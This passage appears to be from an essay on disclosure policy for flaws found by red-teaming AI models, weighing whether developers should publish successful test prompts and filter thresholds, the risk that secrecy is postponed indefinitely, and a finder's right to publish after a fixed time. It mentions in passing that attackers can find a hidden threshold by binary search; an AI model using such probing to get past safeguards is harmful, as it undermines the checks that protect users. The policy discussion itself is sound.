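This line between what to publish and what to keep secret is sensible, although some items are more worth hiding than others. Hiding a threshold gains little, because an attacker can often find it by binary search. A collection of successful test prompts may represent months of expert work, and many attackers who lack the skill to produce it could still use it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, these attackers benefit most from publication.

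Another argument for secrecy is that a developer can publish later what it withholds now but can't withdraw what it has published. The argument is strongest when the possible harm is severe and no fix exists. But it applies equally well every year, so a developer could use it to postpone publication forever, while customers keep using a product whose faults they can't see.

The developer also has its own reasons to prefer secrecy. Swire predicted that companies with market power, and government agencies that face no competition, would hide more than is good for the public. Park and Park observe that software vendors have cited security to protect their business interests, and that AI companies have more recently made similar arguments for keeping models secret. A private warning to the developer works only if someone else can end the secrecy, so the person who found the flaw needs the right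 to publish it after a fixed time.
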